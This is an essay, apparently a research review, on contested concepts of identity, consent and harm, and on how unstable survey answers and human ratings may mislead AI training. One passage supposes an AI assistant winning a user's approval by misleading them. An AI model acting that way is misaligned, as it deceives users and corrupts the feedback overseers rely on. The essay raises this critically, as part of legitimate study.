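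Many people find this hard to accept about themselves, and Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023) gives an argument that explains why. If the person who wakes up will see a white room, and it is indeterminate whether that person is me, then it must be indeterminate whether I will see a white room. But surely I either will see it or won't. Parfit can reply that someone will see the room, that I can know exactly how that person is related to me, and that there is no further fact about whether I will see it. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up something people feel sure of whenever they look forward to a holiday or dread an operation.

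David Lewis offered a way to keep a definite answer. On his account, which Parfit discusses, two people were present from the start. They shared a body and every experience until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac, and then lived separate lives. Parfit replied that before the operation, the first person is already linked by memory and character to the second person's later life, although the two are never the same person. So even on Lewis's account, the link that makes survival worth having can hold between two different people.

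Other critics, following Kant, accept Parfit's theory but say that people have good practical reasons to set it aside when deciding what to do. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these replies fail. Parfit's own position is also awkward, since he thought that the best description of the division is that neither survivor is me. A course handout from NYU asks how an empty question can still have a right answer. The most likely way out is to treat "best" as advice about which description to adopt. Parfit would then be stipulating how to apply the concept rather than reporting how it already applied.

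His larger proposal was that we should care less about identity and care about the psychological links instead. Philosophers still disagree about this more than fifty years after his first paper on the subject, and nobody has needed a ruling because no hospital has had to choose between the halves.

### An earlier refusal and a deceived yes

Dementia slowly breaks many of the same links, and in these cases hospitals do have to decide. Some theories of identity imply that a patient who has lost nearly all memory of her former life is a new person, so the earlier person's signature cannot bind her. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin insisted that this was no "barren semantic question" and that any theory of such patients' rights must resolve it. He concluded that the person survives. If he is right, the care home still faces its problem, because the woman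 who signed the refusal is the same woman who now enjoys the radio.

Early in his medical training, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a 55-year-old woman with advanced dementia. *Losing persons* quotes his description of her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known", despite her condition. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had formally asked not to be treated for any other serious illness if she ever developed dementia. He argued that her carers should obey that request.

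Dworkin had one argument from Margo's autonomy and another from her welfare. People let others make choices that are plainly bad for them, such as smoking, so respect for choice can't rest only on the good it does. *The problem of value change* calls Dworkin's alternative the "integrity view", on which the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own values. Margo can no longer do this, so the only autonomy left to respect is what she exercised earlier.

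The argument from welfare distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as Margo's pleasure in her day. Critical interests concern whether a life as a whole goes well by the standards of the person living it. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, Dworkin thought that patients like Margo lose their sense of their critical interests but still have them, and that these weigh more than her present pleasures. On this view, obeying the document is better for her, even if it shortens a happy life.

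Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should sometimes disregard such a document while the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She wanted carers to assess the patient's current interests. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* reports her view that ideals of dignity or privacy that matter a great deal to a healthy adult may make no difference to the well-being of someone with severe dementia. Acting on those ideals could seriously harm patients for the sake of concerns they no longer have.

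Neither of them treats Margo's present cheerfulness as competent consent. They disagree about whether an old refusal should still be followed once the person who made it can't reconsider it, and no new fact about her brain would obviously settle that. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, however, Jaworska disputed a factual premise. She argued that many patients with dementia can still value things, which is more than wanting them, and so can still form critical interests of their own. If that is true of the care home's resident, her present wishes count for more than Dworkin allowed. The argument would not help with a patient who can no longer value things.

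Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor may act on a written euthanasia request that a patient made before developing severe dementia. The ruling clarified the law for Dutch doctors but did not end the argument. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, which reflects on a Dutch case, still examines whether clinicians should follow the former person's directive or the present patient's wishes.

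Deception separates another pair of features, agreement and knowledge. According to the standard account in philosophy and much of the law, people consent only if they agree knowingly, competently and freely, so lies undermine consent just as incapacity and threats do. American courts have held since the nineteenth century that agreement obtained by fraud does not count as agreement. In 1888, for instance, a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he meant to put her in a brothel.

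*Commonsense Consent* (Roseanna Sommers, 2020) reports five studies of how members of the American public understand consent. In the first, respondents read scenarios in which someone agreed to a proposal that they would have refused had they not been lied to. Large majorities said that the deceived person had consented. Sommers found the same result in more than two dozen scenarios about sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts.

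Sommers concluded that respondents really thought the deceived person had waived a right, and were not just using "consent" loosely to mean that the victim had said yes. To test this, the second study compared deceived agreement with no agreement at all, in one sexual and one medical scenario. The third study compared deception with coercion and incapacity. Respondents largely agreed with philosophers that threats and incapacity invalidate consent, and made an exception only for lies.

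In the last two studies, lies about what the activity was affected people's judgements of consent more than lies about something incidental to it. Judges have long drawn this distinction, and legal scholars have long criticised it. In a follow-up, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for a way to identify lies about the activity itself without asking about consent, which would be circular. She tried two tests from research on how people describe actions, and found that the "by" test predicted judgements of consent but the "basically doing" test did not.

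These answers are too regular to be guesses, but they contradict the standard account, and Sommers cautions that a survey shows what people think, not what is right. This disagreement matters for any system that learns from ratings. If an AI assistant gets a user's approval by misleading them, an untrained rater may well call that consent, while a rater trained in medical ethics will not, and both may be certain of their answer.

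Courts sometimes leave the definition of consent to the jury. Sommers describes how the jury at Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault asked the judge for the legal definition of consent. The judge had no definition to add and told them that the jury "will decide what consent means to them".

### Harm compared with what?

In ordinary injuries, three things happen together: an act causes something bad, the victim ends up worse off than they would have been without the act, and they end up worse off than they had a right to expect. The best-known definition of harm uses only the second. In Hanna's formulation in *Harm* (2015), an event is harmful overall for someone if they would have been better off without it.

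The philosopher Ben Bradley devised a case in which that definition fails. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The definition therefore implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which hardly anyone accepts. It also implies harm where there seems to be none. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, so by the definition Batman has harmed him.

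Another difficulty arises when an act determines who exists. Suppose a woman conceives now, against medical advice, and has a child with a painful condition but a life well worth living. If she had waited a few months, she would have had a different, healthy child. The actual child is not worse off than it would have been, because otherwise it would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. One response is to drop the comparison and define harm as causing someone pain, disease, disability or death. Gardner (2014) rejects that definition but thinks a better account of harm could still solve the problem. The definition leaves out some harms. If a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings, the victim has been harmed despite still being rich.

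Two groups of AI researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate, so a system that looked only at survival would rate them equally. Doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived untreated.

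To capture this, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment:

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the first treatment has an expected harm of zero. The second kills 20 per cent of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

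*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. An act harms someone if the outcome is worse than this default and the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. The test for causation can hold some actual facts fixed while changing the act. In Batman's case, the fixed fact is that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. With that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

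The two definitions disagree about a case that Richens and colleagues constructed. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. If the officer swims out, a first enemy sniper will shoot the soldier. If the officer stays put, a second one will. He stays, and the second sniper kills the soldier. For Richens and colleagues, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way:

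harm = max(0, 0 − 0) = 0

As Richens and colleagues apply the other definition, one may hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire. With that fixed, if the officer swims out, the second sniper doesn't fire either and the soldier lives. By this definition, then, the officer's decision caused the death, and because death is worse than the default, he harmed the soldier. They consider this answer wrong, although holding a fact fixed in the same way gave the right answer about Batman.

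Richens and colleagues could get the same result with a fuller version of their definition, which can ignore effects that pass through some second cause. That is how they handle a robber who strikes just before another robber would have. They choose not to ignore such effects in the soldier's case because they think people have a different kind of harm in mind. Beckers and colleagues complain that this freedom lets users tailor the result, but Richens and colleagues have a good example of why they want it. In one story, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. The same equations describe both stories, yet many people say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no unambiguous answer" for the shooting until someone says which kind of harm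 they mean.

Beckers and colleagues also let users of their definition choose the default against which harm is judged. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed if the default is to receive one, as in the United States, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues say that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life may be disagreeing about the default, and they consider their definition's ability to express this a strength.

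It is a strength, but it leaves the hard part to the overseers. Suppose the care home's system asks whether withholding antibiotics would harm the resident, and more life would be good for her. The first formula counts withholding them as a harm if the default is standard treatment, but not if the default is to follow her signed refusal. A nurse who didn't know whether it was harm is unlikely to know which default is correct. In the non-identity case, both definitions also need a utility for never having existed, and there is no agreed figure for that.

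Later work has not reconciled the causal and counterfactual accounts of harm. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three treatments for tuberculosis, A, B and C. On the counterfactual definition, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They prefer to define harm by expected utility, which avoids this cycle but does not distinguish a treatment that fails from one that kills. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives separate causal and counterfactual accounts.

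Bradley had already given up on repairing the concept of harm. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved concepts. This has some appeal for designers, who could ask separately about pain, lost years of life and broken entitlements. But doctors, legislators and the public have shown no sign of abandoning the concept. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for Europe's AI law.

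### Agreement, convention and dispute

Unlike energy in physics, none of the four concepts has ended up with a single successor that everyone accepts. But people do agree about particular cases. Philosophers, judges and Sommers's respondents all hold that threats and incapacity invalidate consent, and both formal accounts of harm are meant to show that a heart attack harms Batman despite the cannonball. People reached these verdicts without a shared definition and use them to test proposed definitions.

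Treating brain death as death became a convention because hospitals needed an answer and legislatures had the power to choose one. Hospitals had to know whether a patient on a ventilator was a candidate for organ donation or someone whose organs surgeons must not remove. The Dutch ruling on euthanasia requests arose in much the same way. The question of restoring circulation in donors may also be settled by convention, though so far each country has its own. Parfit's divided person, Margo's refusal and the correct default for harm remain in dispute, and a court ruling in Margo's case settles only what doctors may do.

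Doctors can follow the same convention for declaring death without agreeing on what death is. When the Uniform Law Commission asked the experts directly, it found that they did not share a view. But an AI that learned about death from several decades of American hospital records would find doctors applying the brain standard very consistently, and could reasonably infer that they agreed on what death is.

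## What do people say when they have no settled answer?

If the care home's AI asked the staff whether giving antibiotics would respect the resident's consent, most of them would probably say yes or no. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people will give opinions on things they have never thought about, and even on things that don't exist. Psychologists have since found that an answer can depend on the previous question, on the form of the reply, or possibly on a number unrelated to the subject.

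A person with no view may pick an option out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call the result a non-attitude. Other people put together an answer on the spot from things they do believe, which is called a constructed answer. A nurse who says yes because she is thinking of how gladly the resident takes her tablets has revealed something about what she values, even if she would have said no after a mention of the signed refusal. A nurse who says yes to get back to her rounds gives the same reply on the form, but it reveals nothing about her values.

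### Thirteen people in twenty

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

Converse proposed that the public consisted of two groups, people with a fixed opinion and people who guessed afresh each time they were asked. On a typical question, 6 people in 20 might have a fixed opinion. Of the 14 who guessed, 7 would pick the same side twice by chance, so 13 of the 20 would give the same answer both times.

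Converse tested this on a question about whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero. Those who had not switched would include both people with fixed opinions and people who had happened to guess the same side twice, and for this group the model predicted a correlation of 0.47. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. Converse estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on this question. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had sincerely changed their minds.

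In a footnote, Converse considered whether the random answers came from people who understood the question but were evenly torn. He thought this absurd for the question about power and housing, because everyone would have had to be either certain or evenly torn, with nobody merely leaning one way. He was probably right about that question, but nurses who know the resident well and can't decide between her signature and her present wishes may be evenly torn, and their answers over several months could also look like guesses.

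After reanalysing the interviews with a model that allowed for vague wording, Achen (1975) objected in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions, not the respondents. Someone might firmly want private companies to supply electricity and the government to build houses. If one question covers both, her answer will depend on which she thinks of first.

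Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview answered the standard question about it much more consistently than everyone else. Both groups heard the same wording, so the wording could not explain all of the inconsistency.

When a concept has splintered, it is hard to tell whether a question is vague or people have no opinion. The care home could follow Achen's diagnosis and ask more precise questions, one about the signed refusal and one about the resident's present willingness. The nurses might answer both without hesitation and still have no answer to the question about consent.

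### The Public Affairs Act

In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local people about the Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had made up. A third of the sample took a side, according to *Nonattitudes*, Smith's (1981) review of this research. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real laws that almost nobody could have heard of, and between 26 and 31 per cent gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, the proportion taking sides fell from about a third to about a tenth.

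Few of these people seem to have answered at random. One of the laws Schuman and Presser asked about was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents apparently guessed from its name that it would control inflation, and supported it because they wanted that. Their answers were fairly good evidence of their views on inflation but no evidence of their views on bank regulation. Smith concludes that such answers are often not random, and that there is no sharp line between non-attitudes and weak and confused attitudes.

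The same thing happens with ordinary questions. Smith describes a survey that tested whether adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, understood the terms in the questions they were answering. Depending on the question, between 14 and 47 per cent of those who could not define a term gave an opinion anyway.

Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering a "don't know" option typically raised the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, Americans were asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they didn't know was 4.7 per cent when the question didn't mention that option and 22.4 per cent when it did.

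But people say "don't know" for different reasons. In a national survey about wind energy, interviewers recorded 45 per cent of the people who said it as undecided between the options rather than having no opinion. Others may want privacy or hope to finish the interview sooner. Adding "don't know" to the care home's form would reduce guessing, but it would also group a nurse who had thought about the resident all week with one who had never met her.

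### Whatever comes to mind

In May 1987, an American teacher told an interviewer that the government should spend more because the country's schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher said that government was too big and should spend less, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, use this case to illustrate an account of survey answers that differs from both Converse's and Achen's. They argue that most people have no fixed opinion on most issues but have a stock of considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other. When asked a question, they average the considerations that come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently.

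A question can bring a consideration to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure rose to 73 per cent. Presumably the first question made people think about fairness. They may have cared about fairness all along without connecting it to foreign journalists.

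Zaller and Feldman tested their account with a survey of 457 people, 360 of whom gave a second interview a month later. The questions covered job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds, while the other half discussed the issue before answering. Over the two interviews, about three-quarters of those who discussed an issue before answering showed some sign of conflict or ambivalence, compared with 36 to 48 per cent of those who explained themselves afterwards.

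People's reasons also correlated with their answers within a single interview, averaging about 0.4 when the reasons came first and 0.7 when they came afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this difference to errors in recording the answers. Another possibility is that people who have just given an answer mainly mention reasons that support it.

If Zaller and Feldman are right, the teacher's answer in each interview reflected something the teacher cared about rather than a guess. Neither answer showed how the teacher would weigh schools against the size of government, and the teacher may never have weighed them. Similarly, an overseer's constructed answer is evidence about one or two considerations, and recording it as a verdict on all of them is misleading.

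Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject all three explanations as the main cause of changing answers. In 53 surveys, they asked people to choose between two options, usually descriptions of political candidates, and repeated the identical question a few minutes later, after other questions. On average, 23 per cent of people changed their answer. People seemed not to notice the repetition. In an earlier project with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

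Jenke and King found that improving the wording of questions did not reliably make answers more stable, which counts against Achen. Putting the same priming question before both versions did not help either. This fits poorly with Zaller and Feldman's account, under which people who have the same thing on their minds both times should answer more consistently.

Jenke and King think people choose partly at random even when they have a preference. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four different offices. Anyone who wanted the best odds would have chosen A all four times, but 45 per cent did not.

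Suppose a person has a preference and follows it with probability p each time somebody asks. The chance that two answers differ is then:

chance of changing = 2p(1 − p)

If everyone followed their preference about 87 per cent of the time, 23 per cent would change their answer. The same share would change if 54 per cent of people never changed and 46 per cent tossed a coin each time. Converse's third interview can't show which account is right either. If everyone has a preference, people who switch sides are as likely to have moved away from it as towards it, so their second answer does not predict their third, as Converse found. If preferences split evenly, the correlation between the second and third answers of those who didn't switch is also the same on both accounts.

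In the first population, everyone has a preference, and asking each person several times would reveal it. In the second, nearly half the people have no preference, and asking them again would only produce more random answers. The formula that turns ratings into rewards would treat the second population as if it were the first.

### Two bets and a random number

If people have preferences before anyone asks about them, the way of asking should not change which option comes out ahead. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that it can. One of their pairs of bets was:

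- **Safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- **Long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

Their average payoffs are almost identical:

Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot, yet ask a higher price for the long shot when selling. A woman who does this might price the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. If she stood by both her choice and her prices, a dealer could make money from her. She starts with the long shot and gladly swaps it for the dealer's safe bet. The dealer then buys the safe bet from her for $3.80 and sells her back the long shot for $6. She now has the bet she started with and is $2.20 poorer.

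Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students, 127 reversed themselves in this way on every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the prize, since both are sums of money, and don't adjust enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. Both the prize and the odds are worth considering, but the students had no settled way of combining them, so the weight they gave each depended on the form of the question. Slovic and others came to describe such preferences as constructed. A nurse might likewise choose comfort care over antibiotics in a direct comparison, but give antibiotics the higher mark when scoring each plan out of ten.

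Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), reported that an irrelevant number could have a similar effect. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the upper half offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than those in the lower half. Yet the students' prices made sense relative to each other. For example, nearly all the students offered more for a rare wine than for an average one.

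In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. People who had first considered an offer of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer noises. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until a person makes a first decision, which becomes "imprinted" and largely fixes later ones.

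Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) later repeated the exercise with ordinary goods and found very weak effects, and they found none with bets. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. So an arbitrary number may not usually move people's valuations very much.

Even so, these experiments show why consistency is weak evidence of a settled view. Someone who has never priced an unpleasant noise can still work out that a minute of it should cost more than ten seconds. A nurse who decides one hard case about consent almost at random might then decide the next twenty to match it. Shapiro's speakers did something like this with the coloured cards, and he thought it a perfectly competent way to use a word. But an AI that checked the nurse's answers against each other would find no inconsistency, and might conclude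 that she had held a definite view of consent from the start.

### Reasons for the wrong answer

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) complicates the idea that asking overseers to explain their answers should help separate considered answers from guesses. The researchers asked 160 people in Sweden to mark how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current controversies. They then used a magic trick to reverse two of the statements, so that when people turned back to the first page, those statements said the opposite but the marks beside them were unchanged. A person who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale might appear to have agreed that they should.

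The researchers then asked people to read out and explain some of their answers, including the altered ones. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many gave clear and coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a swapped choice.

These people may still have had moral views. They had good reason to trust a form they had filled in themselves, and most people can think of something to say for either side of a question like surveillance. Participants also caught many of the swaps. But the experiment shows that someone can sincerely explain an answer using reasons that played no part in choosing it. If the AI keeps the nurse's reasons along with her reply, it will have a record of what she finds plausible, but perhaps not of why she said yes.

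The psychologist Jonathan Haidt studied the reverse situation, in which people keep a verdict after they run out of reasons for it. In his best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. About 80 per cent of the people who heard the story said it was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, pointing out, for example, that there was no risk of pregnancy. By the end, only 32 per cent thought it was all right, and some of those who still condemned it admitted that they couldn't say why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings and that people add the reasoning later.

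Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that Haidt's interviewers dismissed good reasons. Many participants did not believe the story's claim that the encounter was harmless. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if an interviewer won't accept it. When Royzman and colleagues took these beliefs into account and gave people a chance to clarify their views, almost nobody was truly dumbfounded.

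This criticism matters for overseers because an AI could make the same mistake as the interviewers. A nurse may say that treating the resident would be wrong but be unable to give a reason that fits the categories on the form. She may be guessing, or she may rightly doubt something in the AI's description of the case, such as its statement that the resident seems content.

### Do experts do better?

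In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral questions sways professional philosophers as much as everyone else, even though some philosophers spend their careers on such questions. They used trolley problems, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version, a person can save the five by switching the vehicle to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way is to push somebody into its path. People who see the two versions in one order tend to judge them differently from people who see them in the opposite order.

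Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to avoid bias. They added a version of a well-known problem about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Most people prefer the certain programme when they are told that 200 people will be saved, but prefer the gamble when the same outcome is described as 400 people dying.

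Order and wording both substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, and philosophers were no less susceptible than academics from other fields. Making them wait and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects, and neither did expertise on the issues in question. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that other researchers have confirmed the earlier findings on order.

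This may be consistent with Converse's finding that people with a special interest in an issue gave steadier answers, because those people had probably already taken sides on the policies they were discussing. In a trolley problem, two strong considerations conflict, and a philosopher can understand both without having decided how to weigh them. The order or wording of the questions may then be enough to change the answer.

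The care home could send its query to a clinical ethicist instead of a nurse. The ethicist would know the law on advance refusals, and would be less likely to overlook the signed statement or mistake cheerful acceptance for informed agreement. Her answer would draw on more considerations than the nurse's, but it could still depend on whether the AI described the signed statement or the garden first.

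## Do ratings of AI contain made-up answers, and can they be detected?

People who rate AI replies have an advantage over Converse's respondents, many of whom had never thought about who should supply electric power. Raters can see the replies and only have to say how good they are. That might make their ratings steadier than survey answers, but this is hard to check because developers seldom ask the same person to rate the same reply twice.

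Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found exact repeats in one public dataset and close matches in another. The first, PRISM, contains ratings by 1,500 crowdworkers who chatted with language models, often about controversial subjects (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and did not see the underlying score of 1 to 100 (*PRISM-X*, 2026). In the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), American annotators judged how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100.

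### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of such differences in both datasets. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms. When the researchers checked a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, 55 per cent were inconsistent.

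The PRISM figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Raters scored replies from up to four models to their opening message, and could reasonably give a good reply and a bad one different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, and in 44 of those 65, the same model produced both.

These 44 cases are the best evidence in the study, because the prompt, the reply, the model and the rater were all the same. The two scores were between 15 and 90 points apart, with an average gap of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types, using their own judgement about the subject, the quality of the reply and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it:

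| Type | What lies behind the rating | Proposed treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Discard it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed answer | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A misread reply or a misused scale | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully formed | Train on it | 1 |

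One rater scored the same polite response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which Ghafouri and colleagues classed as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed answer, because the reply could seem balanced or evasive. In one of the cases they classed as artefacts, the AI had only repeated the user's words, and the rater gave it 1 on one occasion and 47 on the other. The only case they classed as a genuine preference involved an AI agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

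The rater may also have been comparing the greeting with other models' replies, in which case it might have scored 100 beside three clumsy replies and 10 beside three charming ones. The classification is also partly circular. All 18 cases of small talk were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had already assumed that nobody could have a real preference about small talk. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed answer can look identical.

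Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Only four involved contested values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed answers and one as a genuine preference. A question about consent is more like those four cases than like the greeting. The four cases suggest that an overseer's unsteady answer would reflect something she cares about, but four is a very small sample.

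### The wording of a dangerous request

PluriHarms raters never saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests, three of which they judged to differ only in wording. For those three pairs, 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

In the starkest example, one rater scored two requests about a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. The first was for steps to override the reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second was for a plan to raise its power output by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed answer, in which different words prompted different judgements of the same danger. But the rater may not have known what boron does in a reactor, and may have taken the second request for an engineer's question about output. If so, the rater misunderstood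 the request, and the score of 0 is little evidence of their view of harm.

Averaging over many raters can remove only some of this inconsistency. On a pair of requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the two averages were 48 and 49. The reactor wording, however, moved the average from 80 to 65, and adding more raters would not reverse that shift.

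In the remaining four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was clearly worse than the other. In about 8 per cent of the paired ratings, the rater reversed this order by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, and others might disagree with some of those judgements.

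Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes the verdicts that developers would train on. They gave each rater an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within one theme / average variance of her scores in random sets of the same size

A ratio well below 1 suggests that the rater has a settled approach to a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, while a ratio near 1 suggests that her scores on it are no more orderly than a random selection. Raters with below-median ratios scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. In simulated panels of five, where a request counted as harmful if most members scored it above 50, removing the high-ratio raters reportedly changed the majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests.

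The 18.6 per cent figure may combine two comparisons. The paper's appendix reports 17 flips when the panels included only the more consistent raters, and 11 when they included only the less consistent ones. Together these would make up 18.6 per cent of about 150 requests.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater might give 20 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 100 to a request for instructions. Her ratio will be higher than if she had given both 100, even if she would give the same scores again next week. Strict raters who rate everything on a dangerous theme near the top of the scale will look consistent, which may partly explain why the raters classed as consistent were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They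 could not predict a rater's ratio from demographics, politics or psychological traits, so developers could not screen for it in advance.

### Defending the other reply

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the choice-blindness trick on people doing an ordinary rating task. Fifty paid online workers picked the better AI reply in each of 20 pairs. After ten of these choices, Wu asked them for their reasons on a new page. Six of these pages displayed the reply they had chosen, and the other four displayed the rejected reply under a heading that said they had selected it.

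Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One pair of replies explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the reply about the planet Venus, then praised the other as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

People's explanations make the result less extreme than it first sounds. In 21 per cent of swaps, the explanation drew on the reply in front of them, as in the Lucifer case. In 34.5 per cent, it drew on the reply they had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. Another 35.5 per cent were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". AI models did most of the work of sorting these explanations, and Wu checked it by hand. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick in a closing questionnaire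 without having objected at the time. Perhaps they assumed the website had made a mistake and didn't think it was their job to say so.

The experiment shows that raters seldom correct a record of their own choice, but it doesn't show that they made up the original choice. In about a third of the swaps, they seem to have remembered what they liked about that choice. If the AI in the care home sends a nurse a summary saying "You judged that treatment would respect her consent", the nurse's failure to object is poor evidence that the summary is right.

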